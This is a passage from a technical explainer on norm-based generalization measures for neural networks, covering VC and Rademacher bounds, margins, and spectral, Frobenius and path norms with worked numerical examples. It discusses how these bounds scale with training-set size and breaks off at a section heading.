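# Path, spectral and Frobenius norms as measures of neural network generalization, and how their scaling with sample size can mislead

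## What a norm-based generalization measure is

Norm-based generalization measures are numbers that researchers compute from the weights of a trained neural network to predict how well it will do on new data. The weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training, and a norm measures the size of a vector or matrix of weights as a single number. The idea is that a network with small weights is in some sense simpler, and that a simple network that fits its training data has probably not memorized it. A short proof supports this idea for linear models. Extending it to deep networks has produced many theorems and a dispute over whether they explain why these networks do well on new data. Most of the measures divide a norm by the square root of the number of training examples, and much of the dispute concerns how that fraction changes as the training set grows.

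### Test error and the failure of parameter counting

A network that classifies images takes pixel values as input, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Learning theory assumes that the n training examples and any future examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The training error is the share of the n examples that the network misclassifies. The test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example, which experimenters estimate on held-out examples. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. Large networks often reach zero training error, which the literature calls interpolation, and the gap then equals the test error.

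A low training error is weak evidence of a low test error, because training adjusts the weights until the training error is low. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which requires the two errors to be close for every function the network could compute with some setting of its weights, including the one that training returns. The central result, as stated in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), is that this guarantee exists exactly when the class of functions has finite capacity, meaning limited flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels, and gets stronger as capacity gets smaller. For problems with two classes, the usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives the corresponding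 bound on the gap between the errors as a constant times √((VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / n), where δ is the probability that the bound fails and n is the number of training examples. For networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and turn negative ones into zero, the VC dimension is roughly the depth times the number of weights, so counting weights seems a sensible way to measure capacity.

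It was nearly useless for the networks people train in practice. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports training a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes. Without explicit regularization, the network fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When all the training labels were replaced with random ones and the training settings were kept the same, the network again fitted every training image but scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. On the ImageNet benchmark, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

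The two CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, the same number of weights and the same n, but the gap is about 14 percentage points for the one trained on true labels and about 90 for the one trained on random labels. A valid bound that depends only on the architecture and n has to cover both, so it cannot be lower than about 0.9, which makes it nearly uninformative for the network trained on true labels. Considering only the functions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, can reach does not by itself solve the problem, because SGD also fit the random labels. Memorizing does not take an unusually large network either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception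 network.

Parameter counting can also understate a model's capacity. The family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension, an old example that Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat. And adding hidden units to a network can lower its test error, even though the larger number of weights would suggest a higher error.

The difference between the two Inception networks must lie in the values of their weights or in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, lists margins, norms, compression, priors, data geometry and algorithmic bias as possible explanations. Norms passed an early test in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), where Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a VGG image network on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. All four norm measures they computed were higher for the random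 labels. A parameter count must fail this test because it is the same in both cases.

### The bound for linear predictors

A linear predictor multiplies an input vector x by a weight vector w to give the sum w·x. The proof that the norm of w controls generalization uses Rademacher complexity, for which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved general risk bounds in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. Its definition closely resembles the random-label experiment. We keep the n training inputs, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those labels, and average that best agreement over all possible tosses. If the outputs are themselves +1 or −1, a class that can match every sequence of labels has complexity 1, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that many neural networks have a complexity of about 1. If the complexity is near zero,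 the class cannot fit random labels, and training error is a reliable guide to test error.

Suppose now that w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. The agreement between w and the coin tosses is w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n, where each σ is +1 or −1. It is largest when w has length M and points along the sum in brackets, and it then equals M times the length of that sum, divided by n. The sum is a random walk of n steps, each no longer than B and each forwards or backwards according to a coin. On average such a walk ends no farther than B√n from where it began. Dividing by n leaves

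Rademacher complexity ≤ M · B / √n.

The bound does not depend on the number of weights. If B is 1, a predictor whose weight vector has length 5 gets a bound of 0.05 at n = 10,000 and 0.025 at n = 40,000, whether it has ten weights or a million. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derived sharp versions of such bounds for several kinds of constraint on w. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, used the linear case as their model of what a bound for deep networks should look like.

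M is a limit that the theorist sets before seeing any data. To replace it with the norm of the trained weights, the theorist proves the bound for a series of limits at once (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), divides the allowed probability of failure among them, and uses the smallest limit that the trained weights satisfy. This loosens the bound only slightly, but the numerator now depends on the outcome of training, which in turn depends on n.

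### Why the margin has to enter

The linear bound holds for losses that change gradually with the output, but the error rate jumps when a wrong class's score passes the right one's. The error rate also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and less for everything else. If we multiply the weights of the last layer by 10, the scores become 40 and 10. Every prediction stays the same, and so does the test error, but the norm of the last layer grows tenfold. Dividing the weights by 1,000 instead would shrink the norm to a thousandth of its size, also without changing the accuracy. As Neyshabur and colleagues point out, this kind of rescaling can make a network's norm arbitrarily small without changing any prediction, so a norm alone cannot bound the error rate.

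The margin supplies the missing scale. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so in the example it was 3 and became 30. Choose a threshold γ and replace the error count with a loss that is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of γ or more, and a straight line in between. This loss is never smaller than the error count, and its slope is 1/γ, which brings a factor 1/γ into the bound. Leaving out a small term for the probability of failure, the result for linear predictors is

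test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + constant · M · B / (γ√n).

Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies both M and the margins by 10, and the ratio M/γ stays where it was.

γ can be chosen in more than one way. The smallest margin in the training set is an awkward choice because a single odd image can determine it, and a larger training set is more likely to contain one. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore used the 5th percentile of the training margins in their plots, while *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) used the 10th. Neyshabur and colleagues also gave a practical reason for never comparing norms without margins. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, approaches zero only as the scores go to infinity, so once a network fits its training set, further training mainly enlarges the weights. The raw norm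 then depends mostly on when training stopped.

### The three norms on small examples

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. W stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3, so its spectral norm is 3.

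The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10, or about 3.16. It is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The singular values of W are the stretch factors 3 and 1, and √(3² + 1²) is again √10. The spectral norm is the largest singular value alone, so it can never exceed the Frobenius norm. The difference can be large in a wide layer. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm of about 31.6.

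The path norm belongs to a whole network. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. Let W hold the weights of the first layer, so that the first hidden unit receives 2x₁ + x₂ and the second x₁ + 2x₂, and let the output weights be 1 and −2. Four paths lead from an input to the output, and the product of the weights along each is

- first input, first hidden unit: 2 × 1 = 2
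- second input, first hidden unit: 1 × 1 = 1
- first input, second hidden unit: 1 × (−2) = −2
- second input, second hidden unit: 2 × (−2) = −4

The sum of the absolute values is the ℓ1 path norm, 9. The square root of the sum of the squares is the ℓ2 path norm, √(4 + 1 + 4 + 16) = 5.

The other two norms of the same network are products across its layers. The output layer is a single row, (1, −2), whose spectral and Frobenius norms are both √5. The product of spectral norms is 3√5, about 6.71, and the product of Frobenius norms is √10 · √5, about 7.07. The network therefore has four "sizes": 5, 6.71, 7.07 and 9. Ranking these against each other would make no sense, but we can usefully compare values of one norm on different networks, or on networks trained with different amounts of data.

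### The exponent arithmetic

Write a bound as a norm term divided by √n. The norm term collects everything that depends on the trained weights, including the division by the margin. If the norm term grows as n to the power a when networks train on larger and larger sets, then

bound ∝ n^a / n^(1/2) = n^(a − 1/2).

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope a − 1/2, so it falls only if a is below 1/2.

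| Exponent a of the norm term | Slope of the bound | Effect on the bound of 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | falls to a tenth |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | falls to about a third |
| 0.5 | 0 | no change |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | about triples |
| 1 | 0.5 | grows tenfold |

Some papers report the norm and others its square, and the two are easy to confuse. Neyshabur and colleagues express capacity as a squared norm over a squared margin, in units of training examples. The bound is then proportional to the square root of the ratio of capacity to n, the number of training examples, so it stays flat if capacity grows in proportion to n.

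Dziugaite and colleagues point out that an expression of the form √(c/n) need not shrink with more data, because c is a random quantity that can grow with the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that a bound, however large, should fall at the same rate as the generalization gap. If the gap falls as n to the power −b, the norm term √c has to grow as n to the power a = 1/2 − b. Without that growth, the bound would fall too fast. For a learning curve (test error plotted against n) with b = 0.2 and no training error, a = 0.3.

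### A slope that comes free

A quantity that does not change with the sample size n, divided by √n, has slope −1/2 on a log-log plot against n for every dataset. For example, the Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, and √(1,649,402/n) is 11.5 for 12,500 training images and 5.7 for 50,000. The value halves when the data quadruple, as one would hope for a network that learns from more examples. But it also halves when the labels are random, even though the test error then stays at 90% regardless of the number of training images.

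Valle-Pérez and Louis raise this objection to VC bounds. When training error is zero, the sharper form of the VC bound falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n for every dataset, whereas measured learning curves fall at rates that depend on the dataset and are often much slower. They cite an explanation from Bousquet and colleagues that the bound covers the worst possible distribution, which may be different at each n. The bound therefore traces an envelope over many learning curves, and the envelope can have a different shape from any of them.

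Measured exponents can be far from 1/2. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted 71 learning curves from nine methods on eight tabular datasets. Each fit is an error floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of n. The exponent of this term, which the methods share within a dataset, was 0.184 for a weather dataset and 0.0055 for one on delivery times. With 100 times more data, this term would fall by a factor of about 2.3 on the first dataset and by less than 3% on the second. A quantity proportional to 1/√n would fall tenfold.

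Measures with trained weights in the numerator can show the same defect. In *Position*, a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a ResNet-50 image network on growing subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They computed a measure that divides the squared length of the weight vector by the variance of the random noise that can be added to the weights before training error rises noticeably. Test error fell most steeply on MNIST and least steeply on CIFAR-10, but the measure had nearly the same values and slope on all three.

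A falling curve is therefore not evidence for a measure. It helps to multiply the measure by √n to isolate the numerator, and to check whether the measure's slope varies across datasets as the slope of the test error does.

### Raw norm, bound and diagnostic

People use the word "norm" loosely for three things, and evidence against one of them often leaves the others untouched.

The raw norm is a property of one set of weights. Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that it can have little to do with test error. The classifier's test error depends only on the direction of its weight vector w, but one can prove a bound on that error that contains the length of w. Lengthening w after training would therefore change the bound but not the error. The length is informative only because the data and the training rule together produced it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in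 which the raw norm is misleading. They fitted MNIST exactly with the smallest-norm solution of a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, and found a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After wavelet preprocessing, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Preprocessing also changes the inputs, and perhaps the factor B with them, so the example is stronger evidence against the raw norm than against the bound.

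A generalization bound is a theorem that holds with its stated probability whatever its numerical value. A bound of 5.7 on an error rate is true but vacuous, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues caution that such a theorem does not show that a particular network generalizes because its norm is small. The norm is used to define a class of functions, all those with norms up to that of the trained network, and the proof establishes uniform convergence over that class.

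A diagnostic is a number used to compare networks. Dziugaite and colleagues drop constants and minor terms, take logarithms where convenient, and check only whether the network with the higher value also has the larger generalization gap. A diagnostic need not correspond to any theorem, and vacuous values are acceptable because only the order matters. Zhang and Louis recommend treating most published bounds for deep networks as diagnostics.

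If a bound rises from 10 to 100 as the training set grows, while the test error falls from 5% to 2%, the theorem behind the bound is still correct. But the bound is a misleading diagnostic for the effect of more data, because it increases as the error decreases.

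## How spectral and Frobenius norms are turned into bounds

The bound for linear predictors contains the length of one weight vector. A deep network has a weight matrix in each layer, and the standard bounds multiply the norms of these matrices. The network has L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and at most h units per layer (its width). Inputs have length at most B, γ is the margin threshold, and n is the number of training examples.

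### Why the norms of the layers multiply

Take two inputs that differ by a vector of length ε. The first layer multiplies the difference by W₁, which makes it at most ‖W₁‖ times as long, where ‖W‖ stands for the spectral norm. The ReLU units cannot lengthen it, because turning negative numbers into zero never moves two numbers farther apart. The second layer stretches the result by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on through the network. The two outputs therefore differ by at most

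‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · ε.

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between inputs. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on this constant. The constant can be smaller than the product because one layer's output may not point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For the small two-layer network used earlier to illustrate the norms, the product is 3√5, about 6.71, but the Lipschitz constant is √20, about 4.47.

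A generalization bound needs the same argument for changes to the weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, add a matrix Uᵢ to each Wᵢ and follow the resulting error through the layers. Let Δᵢ be the distance between the outputs of the original and the altered network after layer i. The next layer stretches this distance by at most ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖. It also adds a new error, at most ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖ times the length of the signal that reaches it, and that signal is no longer than B times the spectral norms so far:

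Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ Δᵢ · (‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖) + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖ · B · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wᵢ‖.

If each ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most 1/L of ‖Wᵢ‖, the altered layers stretch errors by at most 1 + 1/L times as much as the original ones. Over L layers this extra factor stays below e, about 2.72, which leaves

change in output ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_L‖/‖W_L‖).

For example, if each of five layers has spectral norm 2 and the inputs have length 1, changing every layer by 1% moves the output by at most about 4.3. If the spectral norms are 3, the bound is about 33.

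This sensitivity matters for generalization because it determines how precisely the weights must be specified. If coarsely rounding the weights barely changes the outputs, the whole class can be represented by a much shorter list of networks than a sensitive class needs, so it has little room to fit random labels.

### Bounds that multiply Frobenius norms

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended the linear bound to ReLU networks of any depth. They treated a whole family of norms. For the Frobenius norm, written ‖W‖_F, their result is

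Rademacher complexity ≤ √2 · 2^(L−1) · B · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_L‖_F / √n.

The bound holds for fully connected ReLU networks with a single output. Width does not appear in it, so the layers may be infinitely wide.

The proof removes one layer at a time. If a hidden layer has Frobenius norm at most M, the squared lengths of its rows, one row per unit, add up to at most M². The layer best matches the random signs that define Rademacher complexity when one row has length M and the rest are zero, so it contributes a factor of M whatever its width. Removing the ReLU that follows the layer adds another factor of 2. Together with the √2 in front of the bound, the factors of 2 multiply to about 23 for five layers and 741,000 for twenty.

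Golowich and colleagues found a way to avoid nearly all of this. They apply the same peeling argument to an exponential of the match with the coin tosses, and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then collect inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L · ln 2, and a good choice of scale for the exponential reduces this to a square root:

Rademacher complexity ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · B · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_L‖_F / √n.

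The factor in brackets is 3.6 for five layers and 6.3 for twenty. The theorem applies to activations that, like the ReLU, double their output when the input doubles and never move two numbers farther apart.

Golowich and colleagues also asked whether depth should matter once the norms are bounded. It clearly should not if every layer after the first has just one unit with a positive weight, because the network then computes a rescaled linear predictor followed by a ReLU, however deep it is. They proved a general bound without L for networks whose product of Frobenius norms is not much larger than their product of spectral norms. Some layer in such a network must be close to rank 1, so it passes on little more than a single number, and the layers after it act like a function of one variable. But this bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so for a network of fixed depth the bound with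 √L is smaller once n is large.

The product of Frobenius norms remains in all three results, and it can be very large even when the network computes a simple function. Five layers that are 1,024-by-1,024 identity matrices pass every non-negative input through unchanged, and their product of spectral norms is 1. But each has a Frobenius norm of 32, so the product of Frobenius norms is 32⁵, or about 34 million. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) describes the general case, in which each of the L matrices has rank r and all its nonzero singular values are 1. The number of examples that the bound requires then grows as r^L.

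Weight decay, the most common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of all squared weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that limiting this sum, instead of the product of the layers' norms, still leaves an exponential dependence on depth that no better proof can remove.

### Bounds that multiply only spectral norms

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply only the spectral norms and let a larger norm enter through a sum over the layers. They call the result the spectral complexity. For ReLU networks it is

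R = (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) · [ Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The norm with the subscript 2,1 is the sum of the lengths of the rows, where each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. The Mᵢ are reference matrices that one has to choose before seeing the data, and zero is a common choice. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + Õ( B · R · ln h / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

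where Õ hides constants and further logarithms. The theorem covers any number of classes and any activation that maps zero to zero and has a finite Lipschitz constant, which then multiplies the spectral norm of its layer.

The proof counts how many networks are needed to approximate every network in the class on the training inputs. Later layers multiply an approximation error in one layer by at most the product of their spectral norms, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The count for the whole network is the product of the counts for its layers. The bound depends on the logarithm of this count, so the second norm contributes a sum over layers.

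Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro derived a similar expression using PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomized predictor. The main term in the bound is the divergence between the distribution of the randomized weights and a prior that does not depend on the training data. Their proof has four steps.

1. They rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β, which leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged.
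2. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every trained weight, and take as prior a Gaussian with the same σ centred at zero. The divergence is then at most the sum of all squared weights divided by 2σ². More noise makes it smaller.
3. They limit the noise so that, with probability at least 1/2, no score on any input moves by γ/4 or more. The perturbation inequality shows that σ = γ / (42 · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(h ln(4hL))) is small enough.
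4. They put this σ into the divergence. Since β depends on the trained weights and the prior must not, they repeat the argument for a grid of values of β fixed in advance.

The result is

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + O( √( (B² L² h ln(Lh) · ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖² · Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖² + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ) ).

The bound holds for fully connected ReLU networks with inputs of bounded length. In the derivation, the Frobenius norms come from the distance between the weights and the centre of the prior, and the spectral norms come from the limit on the noise.

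The table compares the norm terms of all four bounds for the five identity layers, before division by γ√n. The first two theorems apply to networks with one output, so their entries only show how large the formulas become.

| Bound | Norm term for B = 1, without logarithms of h and n | Five identity layers, h = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | √2 · 2^(L−1) · product of Frobenius norms | 759 million |
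| Golowich and colleagues | (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · product of Frobenius norms | 122 million |
| Bartlett and colleagues | product of spectral norms · [Σ (2,1 norm / spectral norm)^(2/3)]^(3/2) | 11,449 |
| Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro | product of spectral norms · L√h · [Σ (Frobenius norm / spectral norm)²]^(1/2) | 11,449 |

The last two entries agree because all units in an identity layer have weight vectors of the same length. Bartlett and colleagues show in the full version of *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that, in general, the PAC-Bayes version is never the smaller of the two, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten identity layers instead of five, the spectral complexity rises only to about 32,000, while the product of Frobenius norms exceeds 10¹⁵.

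Even 11,449 is far too large to be useful. Dividing it by √50,000 gives 51, and the full version of the bound also has a factor of 72 · ln(2h) · ln n, which is about 5,900 here. The VC bound, which is based on the parameter count, is smaller for this network. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it has Lh = 5,120 in place of 11,449. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro worked out when their bound can be smaller than the VC bound. Even if the product of spectral norms, multiplied by B/γ, is as low as 1, the Frobenius norm of each layer has to be well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. For five layers of width 1,024, the ratio of the two norms therefore has to be well below 14, and the identity matrix has a ratio of 32. Only matrices with some structure meet this condition, such as those with low rank or many similar units.

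The spectral complexity did better as a diagnostic. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms followed the gap between test and training error, but the length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, and dividing it by the margin removed this growth. Margins divided by the spectral complexity also ranked MNIST as easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as almost as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. These comparisons vary the labels, dataset and training time, but none follows a single dataset as n grows.

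### Distance from initialization

The choice of reference matrices Mᵢ can greatly change the spectral complexity. If each Mᵢ is the identity, the five identity layers have a spectral complexity of 0 instead of 11,449. Bartlett and colleagues suggest this choice for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. For other networks, the natural reference is the random matrix where training starts.

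The Frobenius norm measures how far a layer's weights are from zero, but training usually starts from random weights. The usual initialization gives each weight in an h-by-h layer a standard deviation of about 1/√h. The squares of the h² weights add up to about h, so the layer's Frobenius norm is about √h before training, while its spectral norm stays roughly constant as h grows. A wide network therefore has large Frobenius norms whether or not it has been trained.

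In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, first presented at a 2017 workshop, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) used this to argue against measuring weight norms from zero. An untrained network has a small generalization gap at any width, because its weights do not depend on the training data. Yet the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows with width h at least as fast as h^(L−2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the product is large for wide networks even when there is no overfitting.

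They then measured how far training moves the weights from their initial values. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 40 to 5,120 units each on MNIST until at least 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The distance from initialization ranged from roughly 5 to 13 and stayed flat or fell slightly as the width increased. By comparison, the three square layers of such a network start at a distance from zero of about 11 when the width is 40 and about 124 when it is 5,120. The distance from initialization also increased when some of the labels were random, which is expected of a measure of memorization.

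The PAC-Bayes bound can use this distance if the prior is centred at the initial weights instead of at zero. This is valid because the initial weights do not depend on the training data, and Dziugaite and Roy had already done it in a bound they computed numerically. The change removes a factor of about √h, but the bound still grows with width because the spectral norm of the added noise contributes another √h. Nagarajan and Kolter could prove a bound independent of width only for networks without nonlinear activations, and they left the question open for ReLU networks.

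Measuring from the initial weights leaves the product of spectral norms in the bound, since that product describes how the whole trained network stretches its inputs. The distance from initialization hardly depends on the width, but it grows with the sample size n.

### How small increases compound

Because these bounds multiply the layers' spectral norms, they are very sensitive to modest growth in every layer's norm. If the spectral norms of five layers each rise from 2 to 3, their product rises from 32 to 243. The bound becomes 7.6 times as large, and offsetting that takes about 58 times as many training examples.

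If each layer's spectral norm grows as n^c, the product grows as n^(Lc), and the bound's 1/√n factor outweighs this growth only if Lc is below 1/2. For five layers, c must be below 0.1, and for twenty layers below 0.025. With five layers and c = 0.1, a hundred times more data raises each layer's norm by only 58%, which would be easy to overlook in a plot of a single layer. But the product rises tenfold, which cancels the whole benefit of the larger training set. Growth in the other norm raises the bound further, while larger margins lower it, because the product is divided by the margin γ. Nagarajan and Kolter later found that bounds of this kind rise with n on MNIST.

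A layer-wise norm also includes weights that have no effect on the network's output. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, a large weight leading into it still raises the Frobenius norm of its layer but doesn't change the path norm.

### Why the spectral norm is not enough

The spectral norms grow least with width, but limiting their product is not enough to guarantee generalization from a reasonable number of examples, so the bounds also need the second norm. They cannot leave out the product either, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks with a limit on this product is at least proportional to that limit.

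A limit on the product guarantees only that the network's output changes gradually with its input. Many functions have this property, and Golowich and colleagues note that the resulting bound shrinks as n^(−1/D), where D is the input dimension. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving the bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples.

Golowich and colleagues proved that width still matters when the class is narrowed from gradually changing functions in general to networks. With only the spectral norms under control, the Rademacher complexity can be larger by a factor of √h. Their construction needed a network with several outputs, and a large Rademacher complexity does not always mean that learning needs many examples, because a bounded loss can hide large differences in the scores. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) resolved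 both issues by showing that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output can fit every labelling of a set of points with a fixed margin. The number of points grows in proportion to the width h, provided that the inputs have enough dimensions. Doubling the width therefore doubles the number of examples needed in the worst case, even if the spectral norms stay the same.

They explain the effect with a random matrix. Let each entry of an h-by-h matrix be +1/√h or −1/√h, chosen by a coin toss. The signs mostly cancel, so the spectral norm stays below a constant however large h is. If we take the absolute value of every entry, all entries become 1/√h and the spectral norm rises to √h, which is 32 for h = 1,024. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of a single number, so the spectral norm is small only because of cancellations that the activation function can undo. The Frobenius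 norm does not depend on signs and is √h both before and after.

Vardi and colleagues also proved that limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer is enough to make the number of examples needed independent of the width. That number grows with the square of the norms, up to logarithms. Their proof covers only one hidden layer, but it works for any activation that has a finite Lipschitz constant and maps zero to zero, whereas earlier proofs needed activations that scale like the ReLU. They found that limiting the spectral norm, although it is not enough in general, is enough for networks with very smooth activations, such as the error function, and for a class of convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to many patches of an image.

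### Low-rank bounds and other attempts to shrink the product

In the PAC-Bayes bound, the Frobenius norm appears in the ratio ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖². This ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank 1 and is at most the rank, so it is roughly the number of directions in which a layer acts strongly. Ledent and colleagues cite several studies finding that training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank, especially in deep networks. They use this to weaken the dependence on the product of spectral norms as well.

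For each matrix, their bound raises the singular values to a power p and adds them up. The sum is the squared Frobenius norm when p = 2, and it approaches the rank as p approaches 0, because every nonzero singular value then counts as 1. The number of examples the bound requires grows with the product of spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), compared with a power of 2 in the older bounds. For the product of 243 from the earlier example, the older bounds contain a factor of 243², or about 59,000. In the new bound, this factor is about 39 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 0. The theorem holds for all p at once, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training.

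The drawback is that this bound depends directly on width. For small p, the required number of examples is about h · r · L², where r is the rank of the weight matrices. With five layers of width 1,024 and rank 10, that is 256,000 before constants and logarithms, more than the number of examples in MNIST or CIFAR-10. An extension of the theorem replaces the spectral norms of the earlier layers with the size of the signals that the training data produce in those layers, which can be much smaller than the worst case.

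Ledent and colleagues compare their bound with another recent low-rank bound, which has a simpler proof and fewer logarithmic factors. But that bound keeps the full product of spectral norms and includes a constant factor raised to the power L, the number of layers. They estimate the constant to be at least 11, which for five layers gives a factor of more than 160,000.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the noise in the PAC-Bayes proof is chosen. The original proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight and limits its effect through the spectral norm of the noise matrix, which can be a loose estimate. Yi and colleagues use a "sensitivity matrix" to describe how strongly different changes in the weights affect the output, and choose the noise accordingly. Weights that have little effect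 on the output can receive more noise, which reduces the divergence. Depending on the structure they assume for this matrix, they recover older bounds or obtain tighter ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

At p = 0, the low-rank bound of Ledent and colleagues can no longer grow without limit, because the rank of a matrix cannot exceed its width. But if the rank does not change with n, the bound has the same uninformative slope of −1/2 as a bound based on parameter count.

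## How the path norm is computed and what it bounds

A spectral or Frobenius norm product measures each layer separately and multiplies the results. The path norm is instead computed from the weights along each path from input to output. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro motivated it by observing that a large weight into a unit hardly matters if all the weights out of that unit are small.

For each path p from an input to an output, let Φ_p be the product of the weights along it. The two common path norms are

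φ₁ = Σ |Φ_p| (the ℓ1 path norm) and φ₂ = √(Σ Φ_p²) (the ℓ2 path norm).

In a network with biases, a path can also start at a hidden unit, with that unit's bias as the first factor in the product.

### One forward pass instead of a list of paths

ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with skip connections, has on the order of 10⁵³ paths according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026). No computer could list them all, but the path norm does not require a list. To compute φ₁:

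1. Replace every weight by its absolute value.
2. Set every input to 1.
3. Run the network once and add up its outputs.

For φ₂, square the weights in the first step and take the square root of the final sum.

The small network from the start has hidden units that receive 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, and output weights of 1 and −2. If we replace each weight with its absolute value and set both inputs to 1, both hidden units have the value 3, and the output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. If we square the weights instead, both hidden units have the value 4 + 1 = 5, and the output is 1 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 25, whose square root is 5. Listing the four paths gave the same values.

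The method works because no weight is negative after the first step. No unit then receives a negative input, so the ReLUs leave every value unchanged, and every path adds its product to the output.

*A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves the formula for networks with biases, skip connections and pooling, but shows that max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, must be replaced by a sum before the forward pass. A max-pooling unit with two inputs, each with weight 1, returns 1 when both inputs are 1, but its ℓ1 path norm is 2 because it has two paths. Average-pooling over four values counts as four weights of 1/4, which are squared like the other weights when computing φ₂. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) reports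 that the computation took 15 milliseconds for ResNet18 on one graphics processor.

### Rescaling a unit

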